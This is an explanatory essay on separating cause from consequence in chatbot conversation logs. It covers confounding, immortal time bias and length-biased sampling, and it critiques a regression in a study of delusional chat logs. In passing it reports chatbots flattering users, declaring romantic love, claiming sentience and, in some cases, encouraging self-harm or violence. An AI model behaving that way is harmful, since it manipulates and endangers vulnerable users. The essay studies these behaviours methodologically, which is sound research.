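# Separating cause from consequence in conversation logs

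## What is in a conversation log, and what would count as a cause?

A conversation log is the stored text of an exchange between a person and a chatbot, usually with some technical details about each message. Researchers use logs to study harmful chatbot behaviour with real users, such as flattery, declarations of love or claims to be conscious. They often find more of it in long conversations than in short ones. For example, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports this for romantic messages and claims of sentience in the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them.

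This pattern has several possible explanations. Affection may keep people talking. A long conversation may change what the model produces. Lonely people may both draw out affection and talk for longer. Or the pattern may come from how conversations are counted, since one with two hundred replies has more chances to contain a declaration of love than one with three. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what logs contain and defining "cause" precisely enough to measure it.

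### What a log holds

The basic unit of a conversation log is the turn, which is one user message and the chatbot's reply. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had used their right under European law to a copy of their own data. These exports include an identifier for each conversation and each message, the time of each message, and the name of the model.

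When a user asks for a fresh reply, or edits an earlier message and sends it again, ChatGPT's export keeps both versions, so the conversation forms a branching tree. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each tree, the one marked as current or, if none was marked, the deepest. Any rule like this loses useful information, because a user who asks for a different reply is reacting to the first one, and discarding that branch removes the record of the reaction.

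Public collections contain less information about each user. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors could try many models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had posted as public links.

| Log | Time of each message | Link between one user's conversations | Model version |
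|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT export | Yes | Yes, same account | Yes |
| WildChat | Yes | Scrambled internet address | Yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | No | None | Model name |
| ShareChat | ChatGPT and Grok only | None for most platforms | ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini only |

An IP address identifies a person only roughly. To follow individual WildChat users in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) first had to drop 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks.

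These files don't record whether a reply is flattering or romantic. Researchers add such labels afterwards, using the judgement of a person or, because the logs are so large, another language model. These labels can be wrong more often in one direction than the other. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to label replies to distressed users. Gemini applied the label for pushback, a set boundary or a referral to outside help to only about a third of the replies where human coders saw one of these, although it was usually right when it did.

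For questions of cause, missing information matters more than errors in the logs. Most logs lack the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model that the user does not see. The transcripts that Chu and colleagues used from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI also lack the persona that the user or the company had set up, so a reader cannot tell whether an affectionate reply reflects the model's default behaviour or a character that somebody designed as a lover.

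Many chatbots also carry notes about the user from one conversation to the next. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 such notes in their 80 histories. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, and about half held psychological information about the user. So a conversation that looks like a first meeting may start from a long acquaintance. (ChatGPT exports do at least contain a trace of each saved note. Most other logs do not.)

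A log also omits everything outside the app, such as the user's other chatbots and accounts, a divorce, or a night shift. It has no field for why a user left, so someone whose bus arrived looks the same as someone disgusted by the last reply, since neither sends another message. Sometimes a conversation ends without the user deciding to end it. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, excluded the WildChat conversations with OpenAI's o1-mini because every one stopped after the model's first reply.

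### Three things that people call engagement

Turns per conversation is the easiest measure to compute, but it depends on where one conversation ends and the next begins, which is unclear when people return to an old chat with a new subject. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) splits long histories wherever the user's wording changes enough to suggest a new topic. This turns 1.1 million user prompts into about 395,000 conversations, with an average of fewer than three prompts each. A different rule would give different lengths from the same data. A few very long conversations can also distort the average. In the Replika transcripts that Chu and colleagues analysed, they made the mean length almost nineteen times the median.

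Logs are a poor measure of time spent, even though it sounds closer to what people worry about. Yan and colleagues found that ChatGPT users took an average of 26 minutes (1,580 seconds) to send their next message, even after the most extreme pauses were removed. Presumably they were mostly doing something else. For this reason, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health app Ash, caps its measure of session length at 120 minutes.

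Return on a later day is another separate outcome. *Sports Agent* (2026), on a chatbot for questions about sports data, defines seven-day retention as the share of users who come back exactly seven days after their first visit. Between July and October 2026 that share rose to 2.39 times its earlier level, while the share of sessions with three or more questions rose to only 1.5 times. Return and conversation length can presumably also move in opposite directions, since a warm goodbye might end tonight's conversation sooner and bring the user back tomorrow. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes less time in the product as often a sign that it worked, and the same passage lists daily, weekly and monthly return among the things the company tracks.

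Studies of cause and effect therefore tend to choose a narrow measure. Kireyev uses the simplest form of continuation, which is whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. The opposite measure is the hazard of ending, the probability that a conversation that has reached a given turn ends there.

### One reply, two courses of events

A user receives an affectionate reply at turn 12 and then writes again. Would she have written again if the reply had been neutral? Statisticians call what she would do after each reply a potential outcome. Y(1) is her outcome after the affectionate reply, and Y(0) is her outcome after a neutral reply at the same moment. Each equals 1 if she writes again and 0 if she stops. The effect of the affection on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody can compute this difference for a single person, and researchers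 try to estimate the average effect over many people.

Even defining the cause is difficult, because a message has several features at once. An affectionate reply may also be longer than a neutral one, or end in a question, and the user may be responding to the question rather than the affection. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, call this feature bundling. They point out that choosing the messages at random doesn't remove the problem, because any features that accompany the warmth are randomised with it.

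The obvious calculation compares users who received affection with users who did not. With E for an average, the comparison splits into two parts:

E[Y | affectionate] − E[Y | neutral] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | affectionate] + (E[Y(0) | affectionate] − E[Y(0) | neutral])

The first term on the right is the effect of affection on the people who received it. The part in brackets is the difference that would have existed even if everyone had received a neutral reply.

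That second part can be large. Suppose 100 conversations reach turn 12, half of them with lonely users. Lonely users write again 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, whatever reply they receive. Of the 50 lonely users, 40 receive an affectionate reply because they write in a way that invites one, while only 10 of the other 50 do. Then 82% of the users who received affection write again, compared with 58% of those who did not, a gap of 24 percentage points even though the affectionate replies had no effect.

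Loneliness is a confounder in this example because it affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) describes a case from crisis counselling by text message. A congenial client may draw more positive language from the counsellor and may also be easier to satisfy, so positive language would be correlated with good outcomes even if it had no effect. Confounders can also be stable traits. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that heavy users sent more messages per conversation, and that people who would become heavy users behaved differently from early on. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users over time.

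The usual remedy is to compare similar users, such as lonely users with other lonely users. But holding some variables fixed biases the comparison.

A mediator is a step between cause and effect. For example, the affectionate reply may lead the user to confide something personal, which may then lead her to stay. If an analyst compares only users who confided to the same degree, the estimate leaves out this part of the reply's effect.

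A collider is a common effect of two things, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between them even if they are unrelated. Suppose that affectionate replies and loneliness are unrelated, that half of all users are lonely, and that a conversation reaches turn 50 if the user is lonely or the replies are affectionate, and not otherwise. Among conversations that reach turn 50, every user who received neutral replies is lonely, but only half of those who received affectionate replies are. An analyst who studied only these long conversations would wrongly conclude that users of affectionate chatbots are less likely to be lonely. The same bias can arise in donated and shared logs when people choose what to hand over based on how the conversation went.

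Random assignment removes the confounding. If a coin flip determines which users receive affection at turn 12, each group has about 25 lonely users and 25 others, 70% of each group write again, and the false gap of 24 points disappears. Random assignment also balances traits that nobody measured, which adjusting log data cannot guarantee.

However, an experiment only measures the effect of the thing it assigns. Fresh and Shin imagine an experiment that assigns people at random to a rude chatbot. A therapist calms the exchange down and an internet troll inflames it, so the two have very different conversations under the same assignment. The experiment measures the effect of being given a rude chatbot, not the effect of a rude conversation, which the participants helped to create. Experiments are also much smaller than logs. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use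 and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used both automated labels on more than 3 million conversations and a randomised trial with 981 people over 28 days.

### The causal graph over turns

A causal graph is a drawing in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. In a rough graph of a conversation, the user's state (her mood, how lonely she is, how much time she has) affects the message she writes. That message and everything before it form the prefix, and the model produces its reply from the prefix and any hidden instructions and stored notes. Her state and the reply both affect whether she continues. The reply also changes her state, which affects her next message if she continues. The same arrows repeat each turn, always pointing forward in time.

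A user's mood can affect a text chatbot's reply only through what she types and what the system has stored. In principle, then, if two conversations had exactly the same prefix, hidden instructions and notes, and ran on the same model, differences between the two users could not explain any difference between the replies.

Fresh and Shin are pessimistic about using the observed history because they think it may miss traits of the person that influence both the later messages and the outcome. With a chatbot, the main problem seems to be that the log rarely contains the model's complete input. Controlling for that input would block the path from the user's state to the reply. A harder problem that Fresh and Shin raise is that a conversation may have no match to compare it with, because almost every prefix is unique by turn 12.

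### Two different effects

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to measure, stated as a comparison between two possible courses of events. The effect of harmful behaviour on conversation length is one estimand, and the effect of conversation length on harmful behaviour is another.

One causal effect is how much the probability of another user message changes when a single reply is affectionate instead of neutral and the preceding conversation is the same. The definition must also specify which conversations to average over. Kireyev averages over those in which the model actually refused, which can give a different result from averaging over all conversations. He looks only at the user's next message, not at total conversation length, because conversations diverge after the first reply and their later turns are no longer comparable.

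A second causal question is how the accumulated conversation affects the next reply. Here we vary the prefix, and the outcome is the propensity, which is the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour given that prefix. We also need to state which alternative prefix we are comparing against. For example, we could compare forty turns of romance with two turns of romance, or with forty turns of tax advice.

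Researchers can study this second effect without a fresh user by running the model again on an edited prefix, a method known as replay. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces one earlier reply at a time with a neutral placeholder, keeps the user's later messages as recorded, and has the same model regenerate its later replies. This produced 1,440 usable variants across 237 conversations. The recorded user cannot react to the changed replies, so the method isolates the model's side of the exchange.

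Both effects can be present at once. An affectionate reply at turn 12 may make a thirteenth turn more likely, and having that reply in the prefix may make affection at turn 13 more likely. Moore and colleagues allow for this when they write that romance and claims of sentience could promote heavy use or result from it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) sets out to test for it by fitting models of one-way and two-way influence to chat logs, with a separate estimate for each direction, because the logs might equally come from users whose delusions would have grown in the same way whatever the chatbot replied.

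## Why would a harmful behaviour be more common in long conversations?

A log could show more harmful behaviour in long conversations because length leads to the behaviour, because the behaviour prolongs conversations, because something else causes both, or because of how the behaviour is counted. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same log, but each predicts a somewhat different pattern, which researchers can use to tell them apart.

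### Explanations that involve a cause

Affection may keep people talking because a declaration of love invites an answer in a way that a recipe doesn't, and because people like to be flattered. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, these received a thumbs-up more often than average. A thumbs-up doesn't show that the user kept talking, but Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message. If affection prolongs conversations, the hazard of ending should drop right after an affectionate reply, compared with conversations that had gone the same way up to that point. Affection would then be more common in long conversations even if the model were no more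 affectionate at turn 80 than at turn 8.

Length could also bring out the behaviour, because a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. A long conversation may contain more pressure from the user and more of the model's own earlier lapses. Simulated conversations are useful because researchers can fix their length in advance, so the behaviour can't extend them. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user send five messages to each model and looked for sycophancy, meaning flattery or unwarranted agreement. They report that over a sustained exchange, current models either drift slowly into sycophancy or become cold and detached. However, the simulated users followed plans that built up pressure from message to message, so the pressure may explain the drift better than the number of turns does.

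*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that worrying replies to simulated users became more common as the conversation went on. The increase came earlier and was sharper when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or to have their experiences glorified. The content of a conversation may matter more than its length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of analytical conversation lowered the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 1.45 percentage points. Conversation that reflected the user's persona raised the rate in 13 of 14 models compared with conversation about science and technology. The study tested only one length of analytical conversation, so other lengths might give different results.

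A third factor can make a conversation both longer and more likely to include the harmful behaviour, even if neither affects the other. In the crisis counselling logs of Zhang and colleagues, the hour and the day were related to both what people talked about and how the conversation went. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations in the morning and 22% in the afternoon. Conversations averaged 26.9 messages on Sundays and 25.5 on Fridays. These differences are small, but a person's mood or purpose presumably matters more than the hour or day. One person in the logs Moore and colleagues studied was writing a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. A screenplay takes many turns to write and often contains love scenes, so the project could account for both the length and the romance, at least at the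 start.

That same case could also be a feedback loop, in which the love letters kept the user writing and the growing romance in the prefix led the model to write more of them. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tracked 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body, in five-turn conversations between four models and simulated users. When a reply contained one of these behaviours, the next reply was more likely to contain one too. This looks like the half of the loop in which the model's earlier replies affect its later ones.

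This clustering is weak evidence of feedback, though. The simulated conversations about friendship had more human-like behaviour than those about careers, so neighbouring replies in a friendship conversation would tend to match even if neither affected the other. The user's influence on replies can also create misleading correlations. Zhang and colleagues point out that counsellors say "you're welcome" just after clients thank them. The phrase will therefore correlate with successful conversations, but that doesn't show that counsellors should say it more often.

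| Explanation | Pattern that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| The behaviour prolongs the conversation | Users are less likely to leave right after it than users whose conversations had gone the same way so far |
| Length brings out the behaviour | The same user message draws the behaviour more often after a longer prefix, even when researchers fix the length |
| A trait, mood or topic causes both | Long and short conversations differ from the first turns, and the difference shrinks when user, mood and topic are the same |
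| The behaviour and the length feed each other | Changing one reply alters both the later replies and how long the user stays |
| Counting | The behaviour appears in the same share of replies in short and long conversations, but in a larger share of the long conversations |

A change in the user's mood halfway through a conversation is especially hard to detect, because the first turns show no sign of it and its effects look like those of whatever the chatbot had just written.

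### How counting alone produces the pattern

If each reply has a 2% chance of showing the behaviour, independently of the others, a conversation of n turns contains it at least once with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18% for 10 turns and 87% for 100. A researcher who sorted conversations by whether they ever contained the behaviour would find it nearly five times as often in the long ones, although every reply carried the same risk.

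Statistics about first appearances have a similar problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found that for nine of their 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns 2 to 5, which they take as a reason to test models over several turns. But those are four of the conversation's five turns. If a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply, 76% of first appearances would fall in turns 2 to 5. The figure drops below half only if the chance per reply exceeds about 48%, as it does for very common behaviours such as using the word "I". So we would expect this result if the models behaved the same way in every turn.

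*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, cites this result and Moore and colleagues' finding about sentience in longer conversations as evidence that many harmful behaviours first appear later on. Neither statistic shows that a chatbot's fifth reply is riskier than its first. The benchmark's scoring of later replies is still sensible, because most replies in a long conversation are later ones.

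Sharma and colleagues estimate that severe potential to distort a user's beliefs occurs in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations, with higher rates in areas such as relationships and lifestyle. Such rates are useful for judging how many conversations are affected, but they can rise simply because conversations get longer, so comparing topics or years also requires the number of replies.

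### A chatbot whose affection does nothing

The counting problem can also make the behaviour seem to lengthen conversations, even when a chatbot's affection has no effect on anyone. With one hypothetical chatbot, every conversation has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, whatever has happened in it, so the average length is 10 turns. Each reply has a 5% chance of being affectionate, whatever came before. Conversations with at least one affectionate reply then average 15.9 turns, while those with none average 6.9.

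A short calculation gives both numbers. Call a conversation clean until it contains an affectionate reply. A clean conversation stays clean and continues to the next turn only if the reply is neutral (probability 0.95) and the user stays (probability 0.90), which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Each turn therefore has a 0.145 chance of ending the clean run, either because the reply is affectionate or because the conversation ends. Clean runs last 1/0.145 ≈ 6.9 turns on average. Since the chances are the same at every turn, this average is the same whichever of the two events ends the run.

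If the run stops because the user leaves, the conversation is over. If it stops because of an affectionate reply, the conversation still has its ordinary future ahead of it. There is a 90% chance that it continues, and a conversation that continues has an average of 10 turns left:

Average length without affection = 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 6.9 turns

Average length with affection = 6.9 + 0.90 × 10 = 15.9 turns

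The analyst would report that affection more than doubles the length of a conversation, in a world where it does nothing at all. (Moore and colleagues' doubling comes from a different calculation, which counts only the messages after the romantic one.)

### Immortal time

Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias. It means crediting an event with the time that a conversation, or a patient, had to last for the event to occur. Researchers first identified it in the 1970s. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize makes scientists live longer. The prize usually comes years after the discovery, and a scientist who dies in between can't become a winner. If a study measures survival from the discovery's publication, it credits winners with the years they had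 to survive to receive the prize, while colleagues who never won could have died during those years. Matching winners with colleagues by sex, era and institution doesn't remove the bias.

The same mistake can make a drug appear to save lives. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a study of 22,620 older patients in Ontario who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The study classed patients as users of inhaled steroids if they filled a prescription within 90 days of leaving, and found that users had a 29% lower hazard of death. But a patient who died on day 10 had only ten days to fill one. Patients who died early were therefore more likely to be counted as non-users, whether or not the drug worked.

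Yang and colleagues show that counting turns only from the event onwards removes just part of the bias. In the imaginary chatbot example, conversations with affection last an average of 10 turns counted from the first affectionate reply, which is the true average for any conversation from any starting point. Conversations without affection average 6.9 turns. The gap of about three turns remains because the comparison group includes only conversations that ended before any affection occurred, and these are disproportionately short.

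A sound comparison has to treat each conversation as unaffected until the behaviour occurs, as a turn-by-turn survival analysis does. Yang and colleagues warn that even then, subjects who last long enough to receive the exposure may differ from those who don't.

### Who is left at turn 20

Calculating the rate per reply solves the simplest problem. The imaginary chatbot is affectionate in 5% of its replies in conversations of every length, so this rate would show no pattern. Plotting the rate against the turn number can still mislead an analyst about whether the model gets worse as a conversation goes on, because the people still talking at turn 20 are a different mix from the people who were there at turn 1.

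Suppose half of all users are lonely. They receive affectionate replies 10% of the time, and their conversations have a 5% chance of ending after each turn. For everyone else, the figures are 2% and 20%. Across all users, 6% of first replies are affectionate. By turn 20, about 96% of the remaining conversations belong to lonely users, and 9.7% of replies are affectionate. The overall rate rises by more than half because other users' conversations end sooner, even though each user's own rate stays the same.

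This has happened with real logs from other websites. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a Facebook study in which users seemed to spend more time on each post as a session went on. When the researchers compared only sessions of the same length, users spent less and less time on each post. Users who spent longer on each post also had longer sessions, so they made up more of the data at later points. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, answers written later in a session seemed more likely to be accepted, but among sessions of the same length, later answers were less likely to be accepted.

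Comparing conversations of equal length, a natural correction for chatbot logs too, is risky if the behaviour itself affects length. Every 20-turn conversation ends after turn 20, so if affectionate replies discourage people from leaving, the twentieth reply will be neutral more often than the others. The rate of affectionate replies would seem to fall at the end even if the model's tendency to write them had never changed.

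Lerman also recommends a shuffle test, which applies well here. The analyst randomly reorders the replies within each conversation, along with their labels, and plots the rate against turn number again. If the rate still rises, the order of the turns can't be the cause, because shuffling removed it. The rise must come from differences between longer and shorter conversations.

*DelusionEval* (2026) measures how a model's behaviour changes with the amount of earlier conversation in its input. Few conversations have hundreds of earlier messages, so the set of examples changes as the required history grows. For two of the 16 behaviours, no example had the full 350 or 400 messages. To correct for this more directly, the study also analyses the same set of conversation excerpts at every length, so a change in the rate can't come from a change in the examples.

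### Where a random message comes from

Rates per message have their own bias. A message drawn at random from a log probably comes from a long conversation, because long conversations contain more messages. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. If conversations have mean length μ and variance σ², the average length of the conversation around a randomly chosen turn is μ + σ²/μ. For the imaginary chatbot, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 90, that is 19 turns, almost twice the mean.

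Real logs are much more uneven. The 4,761 conversations that Moore and colleagues collected have a median length of 14 messages, a mean of about 82 and a maximum of 5,067. One of the 19 participants accounts for 121,415 of the 391,562 messages (31%), and the top three account for 57%, so a percentage calculated over all messages mostly describes those three people.

Moore and colleagues therefore also calculate each participant's own rate and average those rates, so that everyone counts equally. For some behaviours this makes little difference. They label 75,450 chatbot messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation, which is about 39% of chatbot messages if chatbots wrote half of all messages. The average across participants is 37.5%. The difference is much larger for romantic interest. The 45,086 romantic messages make up about 23% of chatbot messages on the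 same assumption, but the average across participants is 9.1%.

In this sample, romantic messages made up a larger share of what the heaviest users received. Having more messages can't explain this by itself, because a constant risk per reply would give heavy and light users the same rate. The other explanations all remain possible, and with only 19 people, one very heavy user with a romantic chatbot could account for most of the gap.

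## What does the Stanford study of delusional chat logs show?

Moore and colleagues collected these logs to describe what happens between a chatbot and a person who is becoming deluded, and most of their results are descriptive. They also found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The formula behind this number doesn't support reading it as evidence that romance keeps people talking, although romance may well have that effect.

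### The participants and the labels

Many of the 19 participants came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and others had appeared in news stories about chatbots and delusions. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about traveling faster than light. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model notorious for flattery that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

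The team defined 28 codes, each for a kind of message, and had a language model score each of the 391,562 messages from 0 to 10 on every code that applied to its sender. A message received a code's label if it scored at least 7 or at least 9, depending on the code.

By these labels, chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages, counting both participants' and chatbots', showed signs of delusion. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in all but one of the 19 logs. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Encouraging self-harm is a failure whatever caused it, but the importance of the claim about conversation length depends on what causes what.

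### What the length estimate measures

For each kind of message, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression with one data point per message:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × fraction completed + error

The label is 1 if the message shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction completed is the message's position divided by the total length of the conversation, so message 50 of 200 has a fraction of 0.25. Raising e to the power β₁ gives a ratio, which compares the number of messages remaining after a labelled message with the number remaining after an unlabelled one at the same fraction. For romantic messages, whether from the user or the chatbot, the ratio is more than 2. (The result for claims of sentience is less clear. The text of the paper puts the increase at more than 50%, while a figure caption groups these claims with the messages that predict a doubling.)

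An early message has more of the conversation ahead of it than a late one, whatever it contains, so adjusting for position seems sensible. The regression does this using the fraction of the conversation completed, which depends on the total length, including all the messages still to come. At message 50, nobody can know whether the conversation is a quarter finished or nearly over, so the researchers can calculate this fraction only once they know the outcome.

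A little algebra shows what this does. If a conversation has N messages and a fraction f of it is complete, then

remaining = N(1 − f)

log(remaining) = log N + log(1 − f)

Two messages at the same fraction have the same value of log(1 − f), so that term cancels when we compare them, leaving only log N. So at a fixed fraction, β₁ compares the total lengths of the conversations that labelled and unlabelled messages come from.

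Suppose one conversation has 20 messages, none of them romantic, and another has 200, one of them romantic. The regression compares the romantic message with the message the same fraction of the way through the short conversation.

| Where the romantic message comes | Messages left in the long conversation | Messages left in the short conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 180 | 18 | 10 |
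| 50% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The ratio is 10 in every row, regardless of when the romance came. Romance at message 20 might have contributed to the 180 messages that followed, but by message 180 most of the conversation had already happened without it.

The number of messages *before* the romantic one equals N × f, so at a fixed fraction it also varies only with N. An analyst could run the regression backwards and report, with equal justification, that romantic messages come after conversations more than twice as long.

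The published estimate does contain a little information about order. The regression adjusts for the fraction f linearly, but log(1 − f) falls steeply near the end of a conversation. If romantic messages cluster at a particular stage, β₁ can partly reflect that timing. The last message also needs special treatment, because no messages remain after it and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Lerman's shuffle test would show how much the order of the labels matters. If Moore and colleagues shuffled the labels within each conversation, keeping user labels on user messages and chatbot labels on chatbot messages, the algebra implies that the doubling would remain almost unchanged.

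### A real pattern with several possible causes

Counting alone doesn't produce the doubling. β₁ would be zero for the imaginary chatbot whose affection did nothing, because affection makes up the same share of its replies in long and short conversations. The estimate from the real logs therefore shows that, in this sample, romance made up a larger share of the messages in longer conversations. This pattern would appear if romance prolonged conversations, if romance became more common as conversations went on, or if some people were inclined to both romance and long conversations.

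The same regression can miss an effect that exists. Suppose affectionate replies do keep the imaginary chatbot's users talking, but only for one turn, so that a conversation has a 5% chance of ending after an affectionate reply and a 10% chance after a neutral one. Then 5.3% of the replies that users answered are affectionate, whether the conversation lasted five turns or fifty. Of the final replies, after which users left, only 2.6% are affectionate.

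The only evidence of the effect is that difference between final replies and the rest. A regression on the logarithm of the number of remaining messages has to drop the final replies or adjust them artificially. If it drops them, β₁ is zero even though affection halves the chance that a user leaves.

The algebra shows only that we can't use this estimate to determine whether romance affected these 19 people. The same logs might contain better evidence.

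### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to compare messages at the same absolute position, such as message 50 of one conversation with message 50 of another. Matching them this way uses no information from later in either conversation. A romantic message at position 180 would no longer be compared with messages from a 20-message conversation, which has no message 180. For the imaginary chatbot whose affection prolongs conversations, this comparison would give roughly the right answer, an average of about 6% more turns remaining after an affectionate reply than after a neutral one.

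Using absolute position doesn't remove differences between people, which are large in this sample. Among the 14 participants who gave more than one conversation, the median conversation length ranged from 6 messages for one person to 196 for another. If the people with long conversations also had romantic chatbots, the regression would show a strong association between romance and length even if romance had no effect on how long any of them talked.

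Moore and colleagues cluster their standard errors by participant to account for similarities between messages from the same person. This changes the width of the error bars but not the estimate. To compare participants with themselves, the regression would need a separate baseline for each one. The five participants who gave a single conversation would then contribute only comparisons within that conversation.

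A third fix is to replace the number of messages remaining, as the outcome, with the hazard of ending, which is the chance that a conversation ends after a given message if it has lasted that long. The analysis then includes the final replies, where the imaginary chatbot's effect was visible.

A participant's relationship with a chatbot can continue after a conversation ends. Some participants designed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality and pasted it into many new conversations. For such a person, a short conversation may be part of a very long one, and its romantic content may come from a text the chatbot wrote in an earlier conversation.

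### Romantic replies to romantic messages

Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest itself within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

These are ratios of odds, as the figure's caption indicates. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Romance was already common in the logs, at roughly 23% of chatbot messages, so the team's formula puts the chance of at least one romantic message in three at 1 − 0.77³, or 54%. A probability of 54% can't rise 7.4-fold, but multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises it to about 90%.

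This is still a big increase, but part of it probably reflects differences between conversations. The baseline comes from the whole collection, including conversations about physics or careers in which nobody was romantic. Even before the chatbot replies, a romantic user message shows that the conversation is one of the romantic ones.

Suppose that 30% of a log's messages come from romantic role-play, where three quarters of the chatbot's replies are romantic whatever the user has just written. Neither the user nor the chatbot is romantic elsewhere. Then 22.5% of replies across the whole log are romantic, compared with 75% of replies to romantic user messages, because those messages occur only in the role-play. The odds of a romantic reply are about ten times higher after a romantic user message than across the whole log, even though the chatbot isn't responding to the romance in that message.

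Moore and colleagues note that their baseline treats successive messages as independent, and they argue that this understates the contrast. That seems right, since romantic messages cluster and a random group of three messages therefore contains one less often than the formula implies. But a more accurate baseline for the whole collection would still mix romantic conversations with all the others. A better comparison would be with the chatbot's replies to other user messages in the same conversation. Some of the rise would presumably remain, because a chatbot will often answer a declaration of love in kind.

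### When the labeller sees the earlier messages

All of these estimates depend on the labels. To check them, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, ten flagged by the language model and ten chosen at random, and had three people judge each message. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Chatbot behaviour | Kappa, model against human majority | Flagged messages that the human majority accepted |
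|---|---|---|
| Romantic interest | 0.90 | 11 of 12 |
| Claims of sentience | 0.89 | 13 of 14 |
| Facilitating violence | 0.30 | 3 of 10 |
| Misrepresenting its abilities | 0.25 | 5 of 14 |
| Attributing grand significance | 0.24 | 4 of 13 |
| Platonic affection | 0.03 | 1 of 6 |

With only 20 messages per code these figures are rough, but the differences are too large to ignore. The labels for romance and sentience look good. Misrepresented ability and grand significance, which are also among the seven codes with the largest length estimates, have much weaker labels. Moore and colleagues also report that chatbots encouraged users in a third of the cases where users expressed violent thoughts. That number relies on a label that people accepted three times out of ten. (The human judges often disagreed with each other about grand significance and platonic affection, so the definitions may be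 as much at fault as the model.)

Random labelling errors usually make an association look weaker. These errors may not be random, because the language model received the three messages before the one it was judging, and its instructions allowed it to use them to settle ambiguous cases. It might then label a reply such as "I'm here with you" as romantic after a love scene but as ordinary politeness after a question about tax.

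If the model wrongly labels neutral replies as romantic 2% of the time after ordinary messages and 20% of the time after romantic ones, the analyst would find romantic replies ten times as often after romantic messages, even in a log where no reply was romantic. These errors could also distort the length estimate. If love scenes occur mainly in long conversations, the false labels will be concentrated there and make romance look more typical of long conversations than it is.

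An error of this size is unlikely for the romance code, given the strong agreement on it. But the validation pooled messages from every kind of conversation, so it can't show whether the mistakes depend on the preceding messages. Researchers could test this by having people check the labels on replies to romantic messages separately from those on replies to ordinary ones. They could also have the model label replies without context, though it would then mislabel some that make sense only as answers.

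### What donated logs leave out

The team recruits participants through its website, SPIRALS, with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" This is a reasonable way to find rare and serious cases, but the sample contains nobody who talked to a romantic chatbot for months and came to no harm. So the logs can't show whether romance is more common among people who are harmed than among people who aren't.

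Selecting people because they report harm can also create a link between romance and heavy use. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 users, 20% are heavy users, and 20% of both heavy and light users have romantic chatbots. Half of the 400 heavy users with romantic chatbots report harm, compared with 1% of everyone else. A study that recruits everyone who reports harm will find 216 heavy users, 93% of whom have romantic chatbots, and 80 light users, 20% of whom have them.

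The distortion would reverse if either romance or heavy use were enough to cause harm. The sample would then contain many people with only one of them, and each would seem to make the other less likely. Without data from people who weren't harmed, there is no way to know which distortion occurred or whether it is large.

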